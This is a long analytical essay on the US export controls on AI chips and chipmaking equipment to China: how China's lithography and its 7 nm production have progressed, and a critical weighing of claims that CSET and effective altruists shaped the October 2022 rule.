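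BIS addressed renting in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined computing score of 12,000,000, which works out to about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. GPT-4 reportedly used 25,000 A100s, about ten times as many. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked data centres, because BIS counts them together.

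Khan had not known which law would support a control on cloud computing. BIS avoided this question by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the service. This also removed the need for the agreements he had wanted with other countries that have large cloud providers. But a control on exports does not seem to cover Khan's example of a Chinese company that uses a shell company to rent from a US data centre. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the problem as one of data centres in third countries.

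The announcement also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Four years earlier, Treasury had been the department most sceptical of chip controls.

### China's lithography machines

CSET's 2021 forecast that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines has held up so far. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source that it described as 90 percent domestic. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. A weaker source has to shine on each part of the wafer for longer, so an exposure at 15 watts would take about 17 times as long as one at 250 watts.

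Another Chinese group has built a complete EUV prototype, using parts salvaged from older ASML machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that the prototype had not produced any chips by August. People on the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. This supports CSET's view that know-how was China's main shortage. It also shows that Khan and Flynn were too confident that export controls would stop engineers from taking that know-how to China.

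The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, used ASML's history to estimate when China will have its own lithography machines in large-scale commercial use. One method compares whole industries. It took 30 years to get from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, was founded in 2002, and adding 30 years gives 2032. The other method compares individual machines. The Chinese EUV prototype of 2025 resembles tools that ASML had in 2006 or 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV to make 5 nm chips commercially. Adding 12 to 14 years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

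| Machine in large-scale use | Comparing industries | Comparing machines |
|---|---|---|
| ArF immersion, for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges are based on the history of one company, ASML, which had no one to copy. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked, can take its older machines apart, and have far more state money than ASML had. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers. China's photoresist makers have less than 1 percent of the market even for older generations of lithography.

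A month after the forecast appeared, Chinese immersion machines reached customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the maker, Shanghai Aishengna, has delivered five. According to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), the first machines were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day on the news. The forecast concerns large-scale production at 7 nm, and fabs are still testing these five machines at 28 nm, though the article presents the deliveries as an embarrassment for the forecasters. James compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130.

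The deliveries cast more doubt on Khan's 2019 estimate that China's fabs would eventually reach 90 nm at best without imported machines. If the new machines pass their tests, that estimate was wrong. He was closer in his 2021 brief, where he noted that SMEE planned a 28 nm immersion machine "in the near future" and warned that a prototype can take years to become a commercial product. A different Chinese company delivered such a machine more than five years later.

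### SMIC at 7 nm

Khan also predicted that China's advanced fab capacity would freeze or shrink under equipment controls, but it has grown. When Khan wrote, SMIC was making small numbers of 14 nm chips. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes SMIC's engineers working around the clock to increase output at both nodes.

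SMIC made its 7 nm chips without EUV by using multi-patterning, in which a fab splits a dense pattern into several simpler ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. The extra steps take machine time, and each one has to line up precisely with the last. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips the same way.

SMIC's 7 nm chips do not refute Khan's prediction, because it assumed that the Netherlands and Japan would stop selling immersion machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes the chips to ASML machines that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the restrictions. Khan had written in 2021 that denying China only EUV machines would limit it to 7 nm. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project still put China's most advanced node at 7 nm, while TSMC was making chips at 2 nm.

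### Sales and retaliation

Foreign toolmakers sold China far more equipment after 2022 than Khan had projected for 2021. The host of ChinaTalk said exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls took effect. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, increased its total revenue from $25.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $27.2 billion in 2024. Toolmakers have so far avoided the quick losses that critics expected, but they have done so by selling to China, not by replacing Chinese customers with others as Khan had predicted. Chinese fabs probably bought some of this equipment early for fear of the next restriction, in which case the toolmakers will lose those sales later.

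Khan's warning that broad chip controls could do irreparable harm to the American chip industry has not come true. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese business in advanced chips but still became the world's most valuable company because demand elsewhere grew so fast. Khan could not have counted on that growth in 2021, and with weaker demand, the American industry might have suffered as he feared. The controls also did not restrict most ordinary chips.

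He was more clearly wrong to expect limited retaliation. China has since imposed controls on rare earths that extend to goods made in other countries. Estevez blames Trump's tariffs and says that China would have acted in 2022 if chip controls had been the reason, though he concedes that Beijing "learned the playbook of chokepoints" from Washington. But China expanded the rare earth controls in autumn 2025, right after BIS announced that it would extend Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. Export controls therefore probably played some part, even if the 2022 chip rules did not.

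### What the controls changed

Estevez told The Wire China that the controls had slowed China down, as intended, and would lose their effect over time. Chinese companies have to link larger numbers of weaker chips, which cost more and use more power. CSET made the same argument about old chips in 2020. Estevez says Chinese developers themselves call high-end computing power their biggest shortage. Chhabra asked ChinaTalk to consider where China would be if it had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity.

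Critics, many of them in the chip industry, reply that the controls pushed Chinese companies to make their own products and cost American firms the revenue that pays for research. Estevez calls the hope of keeping China dependent "specious". He points to the Made in China 2025 plan, published seven years before the rule, and says that nothing his administration did would have changed China's course.

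The plan shows that China's ambition predated the controls, but the controls may still have affected how fast China pursued it. Even Chhabra gives American policy a role, through the earlier measures against ZTE and Huawei. The AI Futures Project found that Chinese chipmakers bought more domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools in response to controls. In lithography, where they could still get ASML's machines, they avoided Chinese ones. A Chinese executive said in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

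That contrast fits CSET's warning about captive markets, though Chinese etching and deposition tools were also better to begin with. CSET researchers reported in 2025 that China had gained in several kinds of tool but that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint". Khan had expected China to do best outside lithography, so this part of his analysis has proved accurate.

Chinese chipmakers trail TSMC mostly because they lack EUV machines. The October 2022 rule had little to do with that lack, because the Dutch government had withheld the machines since 2019. The rule and its revisions had a narrower effect. They stopped Chinese companies from legally importing the best AI chips and made substitutes harder to produce. For example, a processor from SMIC is much less useful for training without HBM.

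The effect on Chinese AI models is harder to judge. By some measures, they were close behind American ones in 2026. That could mean computing power matters less than CSET thought, or that Chinese developers got it despite the controls. They could buy the A800 until late 2023, and they rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, sometimes in orders worth more than $100 million, according to CSIS. Estevez doubts that smuggling could supply the volume they need and considers remote access the greater risk.

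### What Buchanan would change

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he would not change much about the policy, but that he would have used the 2023 density measure from the start, restricted HBM earlier, and given BIS more capacity to enforce its rules. He also mentioned the option of using the FDPR to ban chipmaking equipment for China outright.

The ban would have been the closest test of CSET's forecasts, because it could have stopped the immersion machine sales that let SMIC expand. Congress is considering a similar measure, the MATCH Act, which Estevez opposes because it would take away room to negotiate. He admits, though, that some governments preferred that Washington impose the FDPR, because they could then blame the United States for the lost sales.

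Buchanan said the best argument against the controls, though he never heard it at the time, was that the American government could not carry them out, partly because BIS had too little money. He rejects that argument. Estevez says BIS has about 175 federal enforcement officers, with two in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, to police chips that mostly never pass through the United States.

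## The dispute over how much CSET contributed

Biden's officials defend the controls as their own policy, but Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, attributes them largely to CSET and the movement behind its funding. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (Jacobin, May 2023), he called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision to restrict chip exports. He went further in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (Jacobin, February 2024), writing that the October 2022 rule "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

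Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide where money and work will do the most good. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces it to Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics, Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity, and early research on the long-term effects of AI. Many of its members are longtermists, who believe that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They worry especially about disasters that could end human history, and many consider advanced AI one of the most likely causes.

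Davis has to show both that this movement shaped CSET's work and that CSET shaped the rule. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, paid for most of CSET's work. But one of its stated reasons was the danger of an AI arms race, which fits poorly with the idea that it was funding a campaign against China. Davis also overstated his earlier findings when, in 2024, he cited his May 2023 article as support for the claim that CSET directed the rule. That article had ended by acknowledging that longtermists might only have approved of the policy and followed it closely.

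Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) makes a similar charge against the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and people and groups affiliated with it have lobbied successfully for strict export controls. This adds little to the case about 2022, because Chhabra joined the company only after he left government. Critics on the right accuse effective altruists of the opposite. Erwin's *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race* compares them to hippies who wanted to destroy America's own nuclear weapons. Since the movement attracts both accusations, a link to it is weak evidence of what a particular official wanted to do about chips.

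### Davis's evidence

Davis relied on public documents and career histories, and he got much of this right. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival. In September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Flynn, Khan's co-author, had worked at the same institute and later ran for Congress with longtermist support. Davis dates Khan's arrival at the NSC to April 2021, a month after Khan's Senate testimony.

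These facts show that people who had publicly called for equipment controls moved into offices that could push for those controls. Davis then argues that advising on the October rule would have been part of Matheny's job at the White House, but this shows only that Matheny could have given such advice. Buchanan has since provided better evidence, telling ChinaTalk that once the group had identified chips, Matheny asked whether the government could "do this for 10 other things". Matheny therefore took part in discussions of the policy, but Buchanan does not name him in the small group that arrived in 2021 wanting to pursue it.

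Davis misdated the NSCAI's report to 2019 and concluded that Congress had heard the case for controls three years before the rule. The advice he quotes, to stay at least two generations ahead of China, appears in the final report, which the commission submitted in March 2021. The Foundation for American Innovation published *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021) on March 4. By then, Biden's incoming technology staff already had instructions to begin work on equipment controls, so the final report came too late to prompt it. The error does not invalidate Davis's chronology, because Matheny had proposed equipment controls to BIS in January 2019.

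Davis also counts the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, as an ally of the longtermists, because Schmidt had warned about AI and his philanthropy had ties to the movement. Some effective altruists disputed this in an online discussion of the article. One thought Schmidt saw AI much as people once saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its competitors. Someone can believe this without giving special weight to the distant future. Davis's case also relies on only two of the fifteen commissioners, and the commission approved the report unanimously.

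Davis's argument is weakest on Kevin Wolf. He named Khan and Wolf as the most significant advocates of restrictions to emerge from CSET, apart from Matheny. But Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, before CSET opened in 2019. Even by Davis's account, Wolf joined CSET only in February 2022, around the time Biden approved the controls. CSET's *Kevin Wolf* describes him as a non-resident fellow and a partner at the law firm Akin Gump. Days after the rule came out, ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* introduced him as a lawyer for many of the affected companies.

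Davis also thought that Wolf's Senate testimony in February 2023 showed inside knowledge of the officials' motives. Wolf said that BIS had avoided using one part of the 2018 export control law so that it would not have to ask for public comments first. But Wolf, a lawyer who had once run the office that writes these rules, could have worked this out from the text. His remark was also about legal procedure, so it is not evidence that longtermist worries about AI influenced the rule.

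In *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy*, Wolf (2023) said that the views he gave the Senate were his own. His main recommendation, published separately in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, was that the producing countries act together. He also supported the October rule, and in Lawfare he and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded that the administration had been right to act when it did, particularly if allies soon joined. But his support does not show that CSET produced the rule.

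### Similar words

Davis saw another sign of CSET's influence in the rule's wording. BIS wrote that China was using supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms, and Davis thought the passage could have come from a CSET paper. Khan and Flynn had listed several of the same uses in 2020.

However, officials had connected supercomputers with weapons long before CSET existed. Rasser and Wolf note that the United States and its allies had for years banned exports to China of the technology needed to produce supercomputers above a certain speed. In 2015, BIS put several Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List. Estevez said at CNAS in October 2022 that the 28 organisations facing extra restrictions under the rule were already on the list. BIS and CSET probably used similar words because both drew on this older policy.

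Talk of chokepoints was also common in Washington. A CNAS report on semiconductors recommended keeping control of "choke point technologies" and working with allies to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its components. CSPC's *The Race for Semiconductor Supremacy* (2021) stressed how heavily Chinese chipmakers relied on American tools. *The Art of Balancing Economic and National Security* (2020), published three months before CSET's main reports, dealt entirely with exports of chipmaking equipment. Some of these writers may have taken ideas from CSET, so their work does not prove that the argument had several independent origins, but an official could have come across it without reading anything by CSET.

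The most serious problem is that Davis treats "semiconductor export controls" as a single policy. Matheny, Khan and Flynn had asked for controls on chipmaking machines, coordinated with allies. CSET's researchers wanted commercial buyers in China to keep access to advanced chips, but BIS cut off that access. If CSET directed the rule, it did so against the advice in its own papers. Davis's argument works better for the people who had left CSET, because they could change their minds once in office.

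### A leading source of ideas

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in "thinking through potential policies" and their likely effects. He was comparing only outside institutions, so CSET could have been the most influential think tank on the subject and still have mattered less than the Pentagon or Sullivan. The two institutions also weren't fully separate, since Matheny belonged to both and the commission cited Khan's work.

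Former officials give more credit to Chhabra than to either institution. Several told The Wire China that he became a key architect of the policy by winning the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that he and his colleagues had stretched existing law as far as it would go. Davis, by contrast, credited Matheny, Khan and Wolf with the leading roles.

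Buchanan also distinguishes between having the idea and getting the government to adopt it. In the summer of 2020 he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that American policy should focus on computing power instead of data. He told ChinaTalk that "many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020" and that the theory was complete long before the government acted. When he made a point in one White House meeting, someone replied that it was great that Professor Buchanan had worked out the theory, but they were dealing with practice.

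In this account, CSET mattered because its researchers had done most of their thinking before they took office, so they could spend 2021 and 2022 getting departments to agree. But Buchanan makes the theory sound more finished than it was. The papers of 2019 and 2020 contain a full argument for equipment controls but no proposal to stop selling AI chips to all of China. That idea either came up during the policy process or had not been published before it.

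One effective altruist who rejected much of Davis's article still agreed that CSET had been a major contributor. This person disputed the claims that the controls had devastated supply chains and failed to achieve their aims, so they were not simply deferring to Davis about CSET. However, they were an outsider and offered no new evidence.

### The case for a smaller role

Estevez, who issued the rule, traces it to the first Trump administration. He told The Wire China that Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security advisor, and people around him had taken the same approach when they stopped sales of EUV lithography machines to China. That effort was under way in the year CSET opened. Estevez explained the Biden controls by drawing on his career buying weapons for the Pentagon. He said American forces should never enter a fair fight, and that giving a rival the best chips was like giving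 it better radar. He did not mention CSET in the interview.

Others trace the policy back further. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist, says in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) that American policy on China had followed a similar course since the Obama administration. A history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, discussed in Phenomenal World (2023), describes how the United States used export controls during the Cold War to keep a lead in strategic technology.

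These accounts explain why American officials were ready to use export controls, but they make the October rule sound more ordinary than it was. Estevez called it "business as usual" for BIS three weeks after it appeared, but Allen told The Wire China that, despite the earlier measures, it was a very big turning point because the chip controls applied to China as a whole. Trump had acted against particular companies and still granted Huawei and SMIC licences for some older technology. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip industry analyst, said one of the biggest surprises was that American companies could no longer sell AI chips to China at all.

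Members of both parties in Congress supported the controls. In *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain technological edge over Chinese military*, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, praised the "landmark rule" and asked for tighter limits. They wrote after the administration had acted, so their letter does not show that Congress caused the decision, but it does suggest that a different administration could have adopted strong controls without much opposition in Congress.

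Sullivan and Biden also made their own choices. Ten days after the controls appeared, Ambrose (2022) called Sullivan an architect of them in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan says that he expected technology to define national security, created a new NSC directorate for it, and considered chip controls his own responsibility. The CSET researchers therefore joined an office that Sullivan had set up for this kind of work. He may have hired them partly because he already agreed with them, in which case some of CSET's apparent influence on him was the result of his choice of staff.

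But Sullivan also says that while he dealt with wars and other crises, staff with long-term assignments would bang on his door and remind him about matters such as chip controls. Buchanan says Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" when few people cared about AI. The two accounts are consistent, with the staff keeping the policy moving and Sullivan protecting it, but only Biden could settle the argument between the departments.

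### Hawks or moderates

Effective altruists have argued online about whether CSET made American policy towards China more or less aggressive. The exchange followed a congressional commission's call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One participant looked through the commission's witnesses and found that CSET, which had testified twice, was the only organisation close to effective altruism. On a quick reading of its testimony, the participant found no clear position for or against an arms race.

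Another participant remembered CSET as a calming influence. They said its early research showed that China was less advanced in AI than many people in Washington believed, and that effective altruists supported the work partly because exaggerated fears could start a race. A critic replied that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness, motivated mainly by the aim of beating China in AI development. CSET's defender conceded that the work on controls was less calming than the rest. Some of its supporters, however, had liked that it held China back without directly speeding up American progress towards AGI.

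The critic also repeated a rumour that many policy specialists close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years. He gave it about a 50 percent chance of being true, warned readers to be sceptical, and invited Matheny and others to clarify their views. A rumour that uncertain cannot support a conclusion about CSET. The critic explained such views by saying that people who work on policy in Washington are penalised heavily for seeming friendly to China. If so, effective altruists may have adopted Washington's views on China more than they shaped them.

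CSET's publications are better evidence than memories of its reputation, and they support both sides. Khan wanted to keep Chinese fabs from advancing, which is a hawkish aim by most standards. He also told the Senate to look for ways to cooperate with China and avoid races to the bottom. Davis found it paradoxical to recommend cooperation alongside tight controls, but the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each restricted what the other could buy. The two aims are compatible unless the controls make cooperation impossible, a risk that CSET's papers discuss very little.

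### What would have happened without CSET

The US would probably have imposed some controls on chipmaking equipment even without CSET. The Trump administration had already used the necessary legal tools against Huawei, put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Dutch over EUV machines. The Pentagon was worried about China's military progress, and the NSC had its own export control expert. During the transition, the new technology staff were told to start on equipment controls, but the published accounts do not identify who gave the instruction. If Chhabra asked for it himself, the instruction is weaker evidence that others wanted the policy.

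Scholars of international relations usually explain such measures by rivalry between great powers. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, accept this explanation as generally correct but find that it does little to predict which economic weapons a government will choose. They add that American law gives the president broad power over national security, which makes export controls easier to use than large industrial programmes. Their argument helps explain why the United States would turn to export controls against China whoever worked at the NSC, but it leaves room for individuals to influence the timing and content of the controls.

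The group from CSET and the NSCAI probably made the most difference to the timing of the controls. In 2021 the White House was occupied with the pandemic and Afghanistan, and then with Ukraine. The Treasury opposed strong controls, and the Commerce Department leaned the same way. Without officials who were already convinced that computing power would decide progress in AI, the administration might not have taken up the subject until ChatGPT made it famous, less than eight weeks after the rule. The administration took more than twenty months to produce its first rule. If it had started when ChatGPT appeared and worked at the same speed, it would have finished around August 2024.

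That date is probably too late. Public alarm would have made officials act faster, and the government restricted exports to Russia immediately after the invasion of Ukraine. But even a year's delay would have mattered, because Chinese companies could have bought A100s and H100s legally until the autumn of 2023. Without CSET, other people might also have argued for the controls. McGuire, who came from the NSCAI, would still have pressed for equipment controls.

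A rule written without this group would probably have covered less. The obvious course for officials following Trump's example was to restrict advanced equipment and add more companies to the Entity List. Banning AI chip sales to every buyer in China required a stronger belief in the importance of large-scale computing, which the former CSET researchers held. How much CSET contributed therefore depends on who first proposed the chip ban, and no published account settles that. If it was Chhabra, Khan or Buchanan, people from CSET were responsible for the most unusual part of the rule, even though CSET's papers had argued against it. CSET's part was considerably smaller if the proposal came from McGuire, the Pentagon or Sullivan.

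The group did not get everything it wanted, either. Buchanan describes his view as "maximalist". Sullivan says he limited the controls because of the risk of Chinese retaliation, the needs of allies and companies, and a wish to leave ordinary commerce alone. He recalls no major fights over whether to use the FDPR to force allies to restrict their equipment sales, because most officials preferred to negotiate. Khan had preferred that too, but so would many diplomats who did not know of him, so his agreement is weak evidence of his influence.

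It is harder to show that CSET's papers had influence separate from that of the people who wrote them. The clearest evidence is that the NSCAI's report cites Khan's January 2021 brief twice. The papers may also have helped their authors get hired, since a published plan for equipment controls is a good qualification for a job that involves designing them. They also gave officials an account of which companies made which machines, at a time when the departments had little expertise of their own.

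The events of 2022 offer a rough test of whether CSET's papers or its former staff had more influence, because CSET was still publishing but its best-known chip researchers had left. CSET researchers advised against a chip embargo in June and, in a separate paper, against equipment controls without allies. The administration did both in October, following the position of CSET's former staff rather than its current papers. However, the embargo paper appeared after Biden had approved the controls, so officials may have read it and decided it was too late to change course.
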